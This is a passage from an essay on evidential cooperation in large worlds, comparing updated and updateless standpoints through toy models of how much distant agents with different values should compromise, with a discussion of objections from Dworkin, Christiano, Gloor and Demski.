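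The test can bring in someone whom the others would rather leave out, as in a game of Finnveden's whose players I have named Ivy, Jon and Kit. Ivy can press a button that takes $1 each from her and Kit and gives $3 to Jon. Jon's button takes $1 each from him and Kit and gives $3 to Ivy. Kit's button takes $1 from her and gives $1 each to Ivy and Jon. Players can also send one another money. If only Ivy and Jon press, they gain $2 each and Kit loses $2. If all three press, the group gains $3 in total, which is less than the $4 that Ivy and Jon can make together without Kit. They therefore can't compensate her fully without ending up worse off than if they had excluded her. But if none of the three knew which player she would be, each would want everyone to press, because the average gain would be $1, compared with about 67 cents if only Ivy and Jon pressed.

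The result of the updateless test depends on how much the agents set aside. Some agents have values that hardly anyone can serve, so they would expect to lose in almost any position. Setting aside only their circumstances would therefore not give them a reason to join. They would be partners only if they also set aside their values, which would require a common scale of utility.

Updateless cooperation still requires correlation between the players. In counterfactual mugging, the person who pays on tails is the same person who would have won the prize on heads, so only her own policy and Omega's prediction of it matter. No. 1 and No. 2, by contrast, are different people. If No. 1 had been lower down the list, she would have received $5 only if the person above her had a policy of giving. Judged from the earlier standpoint, her own policy is therefore good for her only to the extent that it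 is evidence about that other person's policy. Cooperating everywhere except in the last position has an expected benefit of 0.99 × $5*d* and an expected cost of 0.99 × $2, so it is worthwhile only if *d* is above 0.4. An updateless player who thought her choice of policy was no evidence about anyone else's would keep the $2.

Policies might correlate more strongly than acts do, because agents who set aside what distinguishes them face much the same problem. This could also bring the correlation between agents with different values closer to the correlation between agents who share values. But an agent has to construct the starting point for this reasoning by choosing a prior and deciding what to set aside, and she already knows her actual values and position when she does so. DiGiovanni's point about approximations applies here too, since different minds may construct the starting point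 differently. Estimates of *d* are also no easier to check than estimates of the correlation between acts.

Some of the other players may be updated. On the ladder with known positions, updated players who follow the chain of reasoning defect whatever an updateless player does, so her policy is evidence only about the rest. Suppose 30% of the others are updateless and certain to choose the same policy as she does. Her average correlation with another player is then 0.3. For every $2 the policy costs her, she can expect only 0.3 × $5 = $1.50, so she should defect even though she is updateless. If she did cooperate, her successor might well be an updated player, who would take the $5 and keep her own $2.

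If the players could recognise one another, a more selective policy would solve this problem. An updateless player could give only to a successor who follows the same policy. She would receive and pay money less often than if everyone were updateless, both in the same proportion. The policy would be worthwhile whenever the correlation among the updateless players was above 0.4, however few of them there were. Distant agents can't inspect one another, so they would have to guess which values are common among updateless agents.

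An agent can also lose by being too selective about partners. Oesterheld thinks cooperators can safely exclude agents who never cooperate on evidential grounds, because each cooperator knows that this rule won't exclude her. But if she looks for a narrower rule that favours her, she has evidence that others are looking for rules that would exclude her. Updated agents do cooperate on evidential grounds when they expect to gain, given what they know, so an updateless agent who excluded them from every deal would lose the deals in which they would have cooperated.

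Oesterheld observes that doing something for a particular reason is no evidence about how people who reject that reason will act. DiGiovanni, for example, reasons evidentially but rejects updatelessness. If he and Ada could each help the other with little sacrifice, her helping him might be evidence that he would help her. But if she could only lose by helping him, and did so because she would have agreed to it before she knew her position, her choice would give her no reason to expect the same of him.

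## How much compromise each standpoint asks for

An agent that has found partners must still decide how much effort to devote to their values. The two standpoints can lead to very different amounts, and a small model shows why. The model is only an illustration, since nobody knows how quickly returns diminish for distant agents or how strongly their decisions are correlated.

### Splitting one unit of resources

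Suppose two value systems are equally common in a large universe. A-agents want less suffering and B-agents want more art. Each agent has 1 unit of resources to spend on either cause or both. Spending *x* units on a cause produces √*x* units of value for it, so the first resources spent on a cause achieve the most. An agent that spends everything on its own cause produces 1 unit of value. If it splits its resources evenly, it produces about 0.71 units for each cause, or 1.41 in total.

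An A-agent is considering whether to give a share *s* of its resources to art. Its choice is evidence that other A-agents will also give that share to art, which is a loss to its own cause, and that B-agents will give the same share to relieving suffering. Let *r* be its correlation with B-agents divided by its correlation with other A-agents. Leaving out whatever doesn't depend on its choice, the value it can expect for its own cause is proportional to

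√(1 − *s*) + *r*√*s*.

The first term stands for what A-agents still produce for themselves, and the second for what B-agents send back. The total is largest when *s*/(1 − *s*) = *r*², so

best share = *r*²/(1 + *r*²)

proportional gain = √(1 + *r*²) − 1,

where the gain is relative to giving nothing. B-agents face the mirror image of this problem and choose the same share.

The best compromise shrinks quickly as *r* falls. If *r* is 1, each side should give the other half its resources, and its own cause gains 41%. If *r* is 0.5, each should give 20%, for a gain of 12%. If *r* is 0.1, each should give 1%, for a gain of 0.5%.

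Agents who keep 80% for themselves do not expect to gain from compromising further, so they are not making the mistake that Ada and Bo made when they weighted their values differently and missed possible gains. At a share of 20%, an A-agent could still produce 2 more units of art for each unit of relief it gave up, and a B-agent could do the reverse. But each regards the other side's response as only half as strong as its own side's, so it counts the 2 units it would get in return as 1, which only makes up for the unit it would give up.

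A small share also has a disproportionately large effect. With square-root returns, 1% of an agent's resources produces 10% as much value as all of them would. If everyone gave 1%, each cause would be about 9% better off than if everyone gave nothing.

A chooser behind a veil of ignorance that treats the two sides alike counts a unit of art and a unit of relief equally (on whatever scale makes them comparable). The art that A-agents produce is then itself a gain, whether or not B-agents send anything back. The chooser therefore maximizes √(1 − *s*) + √*s*, which amounts to setting *r* to 1, and gives half.

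An updateless agent that keeps its own values still depends on what the other side does, so *r* is still a ratio of correlations, but between policies rather than acts. If the policies of agents with different values are no more alike than their acts, weak correlation reduces this agent's giving as much as it reduces an updated agent's. Setting aside what it has learned helps only if some of that knowledge was lowering *r*.

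### Posterior beliefs and the double decrease

An agent's beliefs about how common each type is can lower *r* in this way. In Treutlein's model there are *n* agents in separate parts of the universe, and *p*(*t*′ | *t*) is the posterior probability that an agent of type *t* gives to any other agent's being of type *t*′. If *u*(*t*′, *t*) is what an agent of type *t*′ produces for the values of type *t*, then an agent of type *t* has expected utility

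EU(*t*) = *u*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × *u*(*t*′, *t*),

where the sum runs over all types, including *t* itself. The first term is what the agent produces for itself. In a large universe it is negligible beside the rest, so a compromise is good for type *t* when

Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × (what *t*′ adds for *t*) > *p*(*t* | *t*) × (what *t* gives up),

with the sum now running over the other types. Posterior beliefs thus set the size of both the gains and the losses.

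Treutlein applies this to two types with square-root returns. Each type thinks any other agent shares its values with probability *p* and has the other type's values with probability 1 − *p*. His formulas for the share and the gain are the ones above, with *r* = (1 − *p*)/*p*. He confirms what he calls a "double decrease" and credits to Stuart Armstrong, in which the gains fall roughly with the square of the other type's probability. An agent that thinks the other type is rarer expects fewer gifts from it and so makes smaller gifts itself, and the other side does the same. When *r* is small, the proportional gain is about *r*²/2, so halving *r* cuts the gain to about a quarter.

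Doubts about whether other agents are similar enough to cooperate have the same effect. Treutlein considers splitting each type into agents who are similar enough and agents who aren't. He argues that, in a large universe, believing that an agent belongs to the second group is equivalent to giving its type a lower probability. We can therefore multiply the two discounts. If the correlation across values is half as strong as within them, and an agent thinks the other side is half as numerous as its own, *r* is 0.25 and the best share is about 6%.

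How steeply the compromise shrinks depends on the returns to resources. Treutlein also tries logarithmic returns, as in Eric Drexler's picture of a "Paretotopia", where reaching a deal at all matters far more than how the parties divide the benefits. The best share to give is then 1 − *p*, or *r*/(1 + *r*), which is 50%, 33% and 9% for *r* = 1, 0.5 and 0.1. If each agent has a billion units of resources and the first unit counts as zero utility, the corresponding gains are 93%, 45% and 8%. With constant returns, agents who can serve both causes equally well should give nothing whenever *r* is below 1. The square-root figures lie between these cases, and an agent with almost nothing useful left to buy for its own cause should give more than those figures indicate.

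Treutlein's model also uses the prior to weight the parties' gains when choosing a compromise. He selects the compromise by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the gains, and follows John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in raising each type's gain to the power of its prior probability. This keeps the outcome the same if we relabel one type as two types with the same options and values. The weighting also seems fair from the ex ante stage, since a more probable type can expect to occupy more of the universe.

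In one of his examples, type 1 has a prior probability of 3/4 and type 2 has 1/4. Types are independent, so all agents have the same beliefs about one another. Without a compromise, the types expect 0.75 and 0.25 units, and the solution gives them about 0.92 and 0.39. Agents of both types then spend about 15% of their resources on the values of type 2. If the two gains had equal exponents, they would spend about 23%. Even a model built on the updated standpoint can therefore use prior probabilities to divide the gains between the parties, although posterior beliefs determine what gains are available.

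### What an agent's own values tell it about others

Compromise can collapse even if all agents' decisions are perfectly correlated. Suppose everyone knows that 90% of agents hold one of two value systems and 10% hold the other, but not which one the majority holds. Before looking at its own values, an agent considers both possibilities equally likely.

An A-agent then takes account of wanting less suffering. If it reasons as though it were a random draw from the population, it was nine times as likely to have these values if A-agents are the majority. So it now thinks there is a 90% chance that they are. The share of the population that it expects to hold its values is

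0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

B-agents reason the same way and also expect to be 82% of the population. For each side, *r* is 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22, and the best share to give is 4.6%. Under the prior, each side expected to be half the population and would have given half.

An A-agent that sets this evidence aside still judges every plan by how much suffering it relieves. By that measure, an even split is 41% better than no compromise when judged from the prior, while giving 4.6% is only 19% better. After the agent updates, the even split looks 14% worse than no compromise.

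Both sides expect to lose from the even split, and at most one of them is right. If A-agents are in fact the majority, the even split gives their cause about 0.71 units per agent in the universe, instead of the 0.9 they would have produced alone. The B-agents' cause also gets 0.71, instead of 0.1. Judging from the prior, an A-agent accepts the risk of being in a majority that loses from the split because it might have been in the minority, which gains about three times as much as the majority loses.

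This disagreement also makes Finnveden's condition for a deal between two sides harder to meet, because population sizes cancel only if everybody agrees about them. Here each side thinks the other is 0.22 times its own size, so even with perfect correlation, the two benefit-to-cost ratios must multiply to more than about 21.

The size of this effect depends on how much an agent can learn about others from its own values. If everyone's values were independent draws with known odds, it would learn nothing. It would still count itself as one agent with its values, but this matters only in a small population. In a three-agent example of Treutlein's, each agent expects two agents of its own type, counting itself, and one of the other, so *r* is 0.5. With billions of agents, *r* would be almost exactly 1. The 90–10 example is extreme in the other direction, because the agents are certain that one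 side dominates and have no other evidence about which side it is. Someone who already knew the values of many independent civilisations would learn little more from her own. Humans know only about life on Earth, where shared ancestry and culture mean that many people's values provide much less evidence than the same number of independent observations.

Weak correlation and this kind of evidence can reduce compromise together. Take the 90–10 example again, but let correlations across values be half as strong as correlations within them:

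| What the agent sets aside | *r* | Share for the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| What its values tell it about how common they are | 0.5 | 20% |
| Its values as well, with both sides treated alike | 1 | 50% |

The middle row assumes that policies correlate no better across values than acts do.

### Whether updating counts the evidence twice

Paul Christiano has argued that evidential reasoners shouldn't update, because updating makes them count the same evidence twice. His example, which *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses, is a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. You start out 50% confident in a mathematical statement, and the calculator reports that it is true. Someone then offers you a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. Apparently, you should be 99% confident in the statement and so refuse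 the bet.

Now suppose the universe contains many copies of you, each with a calculator, and you care about your combined winnings. Your decision settles what every copy who saw "true" will do. If you all bet and the statement is true, the 99% of copies who saw "true" win $1 each, an average gain of $0.99 per copy. If it is false, only 1% saw "true", but they lose $1,000 each, an average loss of $10 per copy. If you weight these averages by your updated probabilities of 99% and 1%, you expect to gain about $0.88 per copy, so you take the bet. If you weight them by the prior, you expect to lose about $4.50 per copy.

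You have used the calculator's report twice, to raise your probability that the statement is true and to determine how many copies share your decision in each case. Christiano thinks an evidential reasoner can't avoid the second use, because evidential reasoning about copies consists of adding up the effects of correlated decisions. He therefore drops the first, and concludes that such a reasoner has to use prior probabilities.

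The same thing happens in the 90–10 example. An A-agent's decision is correlated with those of 90% of the population if A-agents are the majority and 10% if they aren't. So even at prior odds, the majority case accounts for nine times as much of the decision's effect on A-agents' spending. Updating first multiplies the ratio by nine again, to 81 to 1, which is the ratio between the two products, 0.81 and 0.01, that added up to 0.82. If Christiano is right, the A-agent should have kept its credence at one half, and the recommendation to give only 4.6% comes from an error.

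Critics of updating can also point to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Scientists toss a fair coin on Sunday and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't tell the wakings apart. On Sunday, they offer her a bet that pays $15.20 on heads and costs her $14.90 on tails. It is slightly favourable, so she accepts. At each waking, they offer her another bet, which costs her $19.90 on heads and pays $5.10 on tails. On one common way of updating, she now considers tails twice as likely as heads, because tails produces twice as many wakings. As an evidential reasoner, she also expects that if the coin landed tails and she accepts at one waking, she will accept at the other. Accepting therefore seems to be worth about 17 cents, so she does, and she loses $4.70 in total however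 the coin landed.

DiGiovanni gives the same answer as for counterfactual mugging: Beauty should bind herself on Sunday not to take both bets if she can, but otherwise she faces only the second bet when she wakes. He sees no problem with her considering both how likely each outcome of the toss now is and how much her decision brings with it in each case, because these are different questions. He also objects to basing beliefs on a decision theory. A causal reasoner, who doesn't count her copies' choices as results of her own, needs to update to reach sensible odds in the calculator case. On Christiano's approach, someone unsure which decision theory is correct would have to adjust her beliefs about the world to fit her views about how to act. The case against updating also requires the reasoner to care about her copies' winnings as much as her own.

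That last condition is little help to anyone in ECL. A-agents want less suffering wherever it occurs, so they already value what other A-agents achieve as much as what they achieve themselves.

The verdict on the 90–10 example also depends on how an agent updates on the fact that it is the one observing something. DiGiovanni compares three rules:

- The self-indication assumption favours a possible world in proportion to how many observers in it have your evidence.
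- The self-sampling assumption, in the form he discusses, favours a world in proportion to the fraction of its observers who have your evidence.
- A minimal version of self-sampling only rules out worlds where nobody has your evidence.

The first two rules lead an A-agent to expect that 82% of the population shares its values, provided the population is the same size in both cases. Under the minimal rule, it learns nothing, because A-agents exist in either case. It would therefore give half, even though it uses everything that rule counts as evidence. DiGiovanni has some sympathy for this rule, but thinks people should accept or reject it on evidential grounds, not because it produces better bets.

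The minimal rule also does not always protect an evidential reasoner from a Dutch book. DiGiovanni cites a case by Vincent Conitzer in which the rule fails and agents with different evidence make the same decision. ECL regularly involves such agents, since A-agents and B-agents have different values to learn from but may still make the same decision. To guarantee that it does well by its prior, an agent has to choose its policy directly from that prior.

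Clifton, by contrast, thinks the updated evidential reasoner in the calculator case isn't obviously making a mistake or clearly doing worse than someone who just follows the prior. But Clifton thinks such a reasoner does go wrong in a case known as buy-and-copy. In this case, you want to give as much as possible to a charity, and you can buy a $10 ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. You can also create copies of yourself in your present state of mind. You plan to buy the ticket and make 1,000 copies if it wins. If you update by the self-indication assumption, adopting this plan is evidence that you have won, because most of the observers in your position would exist in the world where you did. Your probability of winning rises to 91%, and the ticket appears to be worth $91.

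Clifton blames this result on evidential decision theory. The plan makes good news more likely in the agent's estimate without affecting the lottery, which Clifton calls managing the news. Under a theory based on what would happen if one acted differently, such as functional decision theory, the agent should refuse to buy. Clifton therefore suggests looking at such theories and keeping the updated probabilities, instead of combining evidential reasoning with the prior.

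Clifton's suggestion may solve less of the problem than it seems to. According to *Operationalizing FDT*, an attempt to state functional decision theory precisely, that theory also credits one decision with the acts of many agents, so by default it has the same double-counting problem. Someone who adopted Clifton's suggestion could reject buy-and-copy and still take the 99.9% bet. That is consistent with Clifton's view, since Clifton doesn't mind the bet, but anyone who is sure the bet is a mistake will need another remedy. An A-agent following Clifton's suggestion would presumably still give 4.6%.

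Christiano's side of the dispute is most persuasive when the problem repeats. If you and your copies faced many calculator bets on unrelated statements, you would lose about $4.50 per copy on average each time, by your own standard. An updated agent who saw the series coming would commit to refusing the bets. But the overall balance of values in the universe is a single fact, and an agent learns its own values only once, usually before it has thought about any of this. It will therefore never learn from repeated losses that 4.6% was too little. It does know that everyone on both sides would have preferred a larger share before updating, but whether it should care about that is the original disagreement between the standpoints.

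### Estimates for other people and for aliens

In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden roughly estimates how much weight an agent should give to other values, based on how strongly decisions seem to be correlated. He considers people who care about the very long-term future but disagree about whether to focus on creating good things or preventing terrible ones. The argument for cooperation is nearly the same for both groups, which suggests that a decision by someone in one group is about equally good evidence about what people in either group will do. But a person's decision is probably the strongest evidence about agents who closely resemble them, including in their values. Averaging over his uncertainty, Finnveden thinks his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his own, so he concludes that he should care at least 10% as much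 about their values as about his. For the values of a random alien civilisation, he would be surprised if the right figure were above 50%.

The share of resources that these weights justify spending on the other side's values can be much smaller than the weights themselves. In the square-root model, when the two sides are equally numerous, an agent that gives the other side's values a weight of 10% spends only 1% of its resources on them, and an agent that gives them a weight of 50% spends 20%. With logarithmic returns, the same weights lead to spending 9% and 33%.

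If humanity died out, aliens might eventually settle some of the space that humans would have used. Finnveden reasons that even if aliens were certain to settle all of it, at least half the value would be lost, because their values get a weight of at most one half. ECL therefore gives people who want to prevent extinction only a modest reason to change their priorities.

The number of agents who share a value matters as well as the correlation with them. Suppose ten times as many agents share someone's dislike of suffering as share her idea of a good future, but her correlation with them is half as strong on average. Finnveden calculates that work against suffering is then five times as valuable to her as it would otherwise have been. He counts agents in proportion to their power, so an agent with a hundred times the resources counts a hundred times as much.

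### The beggar and the millionaire

Oesterheld's example of the millionaire who compromises with a beggar is about whether power should count in this way. He gives no figures, but we can calculate some with the square-root model. Suppose each A-agent has 100 units of resources and each B-agent has 1, the two groups are the same size, and all decisions are perfectly correlated. Without a compromise, each A-agent produces 10 units of value for its cause and each B-agent produces 1. Under a compromise, all agents divide their resources between the causes in the same proportions, because they all maximise the same weighted sum.

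| Rule for the compromise | Share spent on the beggars' cause | Millionaires' cause (10 without a deal) | Beggars' cause (1 without a deal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50% | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Nash bargaining solution, equal exponents | 7.5% | 10.6 | 3.0 |
| Equal gains | 2.8% | 10.8 | 1.8 |
| Gains in proportion to resources | 0.8% | 11.0 | 1.0 |

From the updated standpoint, a millionaire rejects equal weights because her cause would do 22% worse under them than without a deal. She gains if the beggars' cause receives less than about 17% of everyone's resources, and the beggars gain if it receives more than about 0.8%. Her power matters because she has more to lose by joining and the beggars can do so little for her cause in return. In Treutlein's formula, a type that can do little for others counts the same as one that others merely think is rare. This range leaves open where the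 compromise should fall. The last rule, which follows Oesterheld's suggestion that gains might be proportional to the resources each side contributes, gives the beggars almost none of the benefit.

An updateless agent that sets aside only its circumstances asks what it would have agreed to before it knew whether its side was rich. Suppose each side was equally likely to be the rich one. Without a deal, an agent on either side expects 5.5 units for its cause. With equal weights, it expects 7.8 whichever side is rich. Both sides would therefore choose equal weights, and a millionaire who followed that policy would accept a result that she would refuse on the updated standpoint. She would disregard her wealth because, before she knew her circumstances, she was equally likely to be a beggar.

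That answer changes if agents' wealth tends to depend on their values. For example, people who want to reshape the world may acquire more wealth than people who want to leave the world alone. If A-agents had a 90% chance of being the rich side, they would expect 9.1 units without a deal even before learning their circumstances. They would then refuse any deal that gave more than about 32% of everyone's resources to the other cause. Setting aside one's circumstances removes the effect of luck on the weights, but the weights still reflect any reliable link between agents' values and their wealth.

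Only a veil over values removes that link as well. Someone with an equal chance of being any of these agents, and a common scale for their utilities, gives the two causes equal weight however the money is distributed. But the number of agents on each side still matters to her. If she knew that A-agents outnumbered B-agents by nine to one, she would give their cause nine times the weight, because she would be nine times as likely to be one of them. The B-agents' cause would receive only 1.2% of everyone's resources. To give it half, she would need an equal chance of having either set of values, regardless of how many agents hold each.

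## Whether a bargain nobody was ignorant enough to make can bind

A millionaire who accepts equal weights for the beggars' cause knows that her own cause would do better without a deal. The argument that she should accept them anyway, and that Ada should help Bo, has four premises:

- From a suitable state of ignorance, everyone would prefer a wide compromise that includes agents who can give little or nothing in return.
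- A rational agent follows the policy that it would have chosen in that state.
- There is such a state for an agent's values as well as for its circumstances.
- Other agents reason the same way, so an agent that follows the policy has evidence that they follow it too.

The claim about what everyone would prefer is plausible when agents are ignorant only of their circumstances. When they are also ignorant of their values, the claim requires a common scale of utility. The other premises face more serious objections.

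### Why a known loser should pay

Ada can object that she never agreed to anything. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection to Rawls in *The Original Position* (1973), writing that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". An actual contract gives people a reason to do what it requires, even if one of them misjudged her interests when she signed. If they never signed but would have, their only reasons to do what it requires are the ones that would have led them to sign.

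Dworkin imagines two poker players who find in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One wants to throw in the hand. The other refuses because she is about to win, although before the game she would have agreed to throw in the hand if this happened. Pointing this out is only a way of arguing that throwing in the hand is fair, and it gives her no separate reason to do so. In another example, a man who doesn't know what his painting is worth would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. The fact that he would have accepted $100 on Monday doesn't make it fair for a court to force him to sell at that price on Wednesday.

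Ada's position is like that of the painting's owner. She would have agreed to help Bo if someone had asked her before she knew what each of them could do, but nobody asked. The owner doesn't seem to have even a weak reason to sell voluntarily at Monday's price, so the comparison seems to hold even though Dworkin was discussing coercion and nobody can force Ada to do anything.

Dworkin also has a reply to the argument that Ada should ignore her position because taking advantage of it would be unfair. If refusing to help Bo is plainly unfair, fairness alone requires her to help him, and the imagined ignorance adds nothing. Otherwise, we still need a reason why she should disregard what she knows. Rawls's answer, which Dworkin quotes, was that the conditions of his original position are "ones that we do in fact accept", or could come to accept on reflection. This may satisfy someone already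 committed to impartiality between value systems, but ECL is supposed to appeal to agents who aren't.

Meacham offers a defence that doesn't depend on agreement. His policy-based rule tells an agent how to choose now, so Dworkin's objection doesn't apply to it. Meacham judges such rules by how they perform, and one of his cases, taken from Frank Arntzenius, shows how costly updating can be. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. The Red Sox bet then looks better either way, because it wins more if you will win and loses less if you will lose. An updated evidential reasoner therefore always backs the Red Sox and expects to lose $7 over the series, while someone who follows the best policy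 ignores the predictor, always backs the Yankees and expects to win $7.

As with Eve and Satan's apple, Meacham counts this loss against updating, because a rule that compares whole policies avoids it without any binding.

This is a good argument about the baseball bets, but it doesn't carry over easily to Ada. Someone who ignores the predictor can expect to end the series richer than someone who listens, and Eve also does better if she follows the best policy. If Ada follows the best policy, she ends up 1 unit worse off than if she had refused, and someone else benefits. Meacham's rule may still be correct in her case, but examples in which people gain by following it don't show that it is.

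Ada can also refuse without being inconsistent. A commenter on Martín Soto's 2024 essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* points out that philosophers already have a theory, sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts what she will later want and makes only plans she will keep. Such an agent refuses to pay Omega without abandoning any plan, because she never planned to pay. Wei Dai replies that she would still have changed her decision theory before the coin landed if she could, but Ada had no chance to do so.

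Abram Demski raises another doubt in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory. Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid you $10,000 each week that it predicted you would have paid $100 after tails. Judged from before the toss, paying is worth $4,950 a week, so a strict updateless agent never stops paying. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay at first would feel foolish by the hundredth week, after giving away $10,000.

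Ada's situation is closer to this than to a single meeting with Omega. The single fact that she can help Bo and he can't help her could require her to give something up every year of her life. A strict updateless reasoner can say that if the first sacrifice was right, so is the hundredth, because nothing relevant has changed. I find this convincing as far as it goes, but by the same argument, anyone who thinks the hundredth is foolish has a reason to doubt the first.

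### No original position

Even if a rational agent should do what she would have chosen in ignorance, we still need to find the right state of ignorance. Lukas Gloor, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), discusses this in CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*. He describes the piece as unpolished and its section on updatelessness as "probably confused at least in parts".

Gloor explains the appeal of updatelessness with an example of two brothers who share a pizza. One likes pizza more and is hungrier tonight. Half each would normally be fair, but before they knew who would be hungrier, they could have agreed that the hungrier brother would get more. Suppose there are eight slices, each worth 3 units to the hungrier brother and 1 to the other. An equal split gives them 12 and 4, an average of 8. If the hungrier brother gets six, they get 18 and 2 units, an average of 10. An updateless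 brother who turns out to be less hungry therefore gives up two of his four slices.

The brothers could have made this deal about hunger, because on some earlier evening both wanted to eat well and neither knew who would be hungrier tonight. They could even have made a similar deal about taste before they first tried pizza. Each wanted to enjoy his food, whatever he turned out to like, so each had a stake in the agreement. But Ada has no similar stake in a deal about values, because she doesn't want less suffering as a means of satisfying some more basic wish that she and Bo share.

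Gloor objects that ECL has no "true original position". People already have values when they first hear about it, and even those who have barely thought about the details will have a rough idea of whether an updateless compromise would favour them. A utilitarian, for example, can guess that utilitarianism is simple enough for many civilisations to have thought of it, while someone whose values come from one local tradition can guess that hardly anyone elsewhere has heard of those values.

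Gloor considers two replies. One is to place the state of ignorance at the time a person first understood decision theory well enough to see the benefits of updatelessness. The other is to commit now to acting as if one had committed earlier, in case further thought shows that an earlier commitment would have been rational. He suspects that people should take this second approach if they try updatelessness at all. Both proposals could cover facts that Ada has not yet learned, such as how easily distant civilisations can relieve suffering. But she wanted less suffering long before she could understand either proposal, so neither gives her a time when she was ignorant of her values.

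### A prior from before any reasoning

The remaining option, which Gloor calls extreme and admits he doesn't understand, is a *logical prior*. Ordinary priors cover facts that we have to observe, such as how a coin landed. A logical prior also covers facts that we could in principle calculate, such as the trillionth digit of pi, and gives them the probabilities they would have before anyone calculated them. If Omega used this digit instead of a coin, an agent with a suitable logical prior would still pay, even though the digit could never have been different.

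To use a logical prior in ECL, Ada would have to set aside what she has worked out about how easily others could serve each set of values. To set aside her knowledge of her own values too, she would have to treat them as the result of a calculation she had not yet done. Nobody has ever been in this state of ignorance, since anyone who can think about a logical prior has already done a good deal of reasoning. Ada would have to construct the prior, and it is not clear how she should choose its probabilities.

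She might give every set of values an equal chance, but then the result depends on how she divides them up. If she lists relief of suffering and art, each gets half the weight, but if she splits art into painting and music, each of the three gets a third. With square-root returns for each cause on the list, the split reduces the share of resources for relieving suffering from 50% to 33%, although nobody's values have changed.

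She might try to avoid this problem by including every possible set of values. For every agent who wants less suffering, she would then have to include a possible agent who wants more of it just as strongly. Whatever a policy gains for one of them it loses for the other, so if they are equally likely, they cancel out. If this is true of every set of values, all policies have the same average value and she has no reason to prefer any of them. Bargaining between the possible values doesn't help either. *Geometric UDT* acknowledges that no change can benefit everyone if each set of values has an exact opposite.

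So Ada needs to give some values more weight than others. The natural candidates are the values that evolution and culture are likely to produce, but she knows about evolution and culture from observation. If she may use that knowledge, she needs to explain why she may not also use her knowledge of her own values.

A broad prior can also give absurd possibilities great influence. Demski imagines a Lizard World whose inhabitants reward people for behaving elsewhere as updated agents would. Like No-mega, the lizards can make it best to refuse Omega, even if they are unlikely to exist. Suppose you give them a 1% chance of existing, and they would pay you $1 million for refusing Omega on Earth. Refusing is worth $10,000, while paying Omega is worth 99% of $4,950. An updateless agent keeps refusing Omega even after she learns that she lives on Earth, because her prior never changes. Demski points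 out that agents need broad priors to learn about an unfamiliar world, but that a strict updateless agent with a broad prior may never act on what she learns.

The best reply would be to show that one prior is correct and that all careful reasoners could find it. Meacham mentions two options, the probabilities an agent ought to have without any evidence and, following a suggestion by Dennis Whitcomb, the initial probabilities of an ideal person in the agent's situation. If either gave everyone the same prior, distant agents could all start from it without communicating. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and SMK consider general principles for choosing a prior, such as equal probabilities or a preference for simple hypotheses. They doubt that a complete procedure would usually be practical to compute, and they are not sure that reasonable principles for choosing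 logical priors exist.

Demski explains why an updateless agent can't choose a prior by accuracy alone. After a coin lands tails, the most accurate probability of tails is 100%, and an agent with that prior would refuse to pay Omega. To justify paying, the agent has to say why 50% is the right starting point even though it is less accurate. Demski concludes that updateless reasoning needs a standard for priors besides accuracy. Even an objective prior over facts about the universe would not settle how likely Ada was to have been Bo, or how to compare suffering with art.

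### Expected winners and expected losers

ECL also requires an agent's commitment to be evidence that others will commit too. Gloor argues that even small differences between agents can weaken this evidence. If someone becomes updateless because she has a good feeling about which side she will be on, she can't expect people without that feeling to do the same.

He calls a related mistake *superrationalizing*. An agent makes it when it thinks it is following a rule that everyone would accept, but is guided by something specific to its own position. Suppose that most value systems favour the same projects as the Straightforwardists, while the Complicatedists have unusual priorities that take effort to understand. A Straightforwardist might decide that everyone should support whatever is most obviously popular. She would be wrong to expect the Complicatedists to reason as she does, because the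 popularity of her projects helped make the rule attractive to her.

The problem affects expected losers as well. Bo gains from a policy of unconditional help and can't be called on to give anything, so he will probably endorse it whatever Ada does. If she thinks he is 95% likely to endorse it if she does and 90% likely if she doesn't, the correlation is only 0.05. From behind a veil that hid only their circumstances, she would need a correlation above 0.1 to justify the policy. So Ada can be confident that the winners have endorsed the policy and still have little reason to endorse it herself.

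The objection is much weaker when the gains are large and nobody yet knows who will win. Suppose the losing side of a deal gives up 1 unit and the winning side gains 10. If everyone's decisions are perfectly correlated, an agent should accept as long as its chance of being on the winning side is above 1/11, or about 9%. An optimist who puts her chance at 60% and a pessimist who puts hers at 40% therefore both have good reason to accept. But if the winning side gains only 1.2 units, the chance must be above about 45%, so the optimist accepts and the pessimist refuses. Rough ignorance can therefore support very profitable deals, but it can't give a reason to an agent that already knows it has lost.

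Agents might restore the correlation by making a more abstract choice. Gloor himself suggests that whether two decision situations are alike depends on how abstractly the agents describe them. Agents in different positions can choose the same general method of cooperation even if it leads them to act differently. Finnveden likewise looks for "analogous actions" that agents in very asymmetric situations could take. Ada and Bo can't make the same gift, but both can ask whether to follow the policy that would have been best before they knew their positions.

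This works well for deals in which each side still expects to gain. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser have different things to offer, but both can decide, for the same reason, to take part in deals that are good for their own values. It works less well for Ada and Bo. They can put the question in the same words, but she can easily work out that she will lose 1 unit by answering yes, and he can work out that he will gain 10. If this affects their answers, their decisions aren't alike, even though the abstract wording is the same. They would have to answer before working out what the policy means for them, which is why Gloor sees a case for committing before thinking much more about what ECL implies. Ada can no longer do this because her loss is already obvious.

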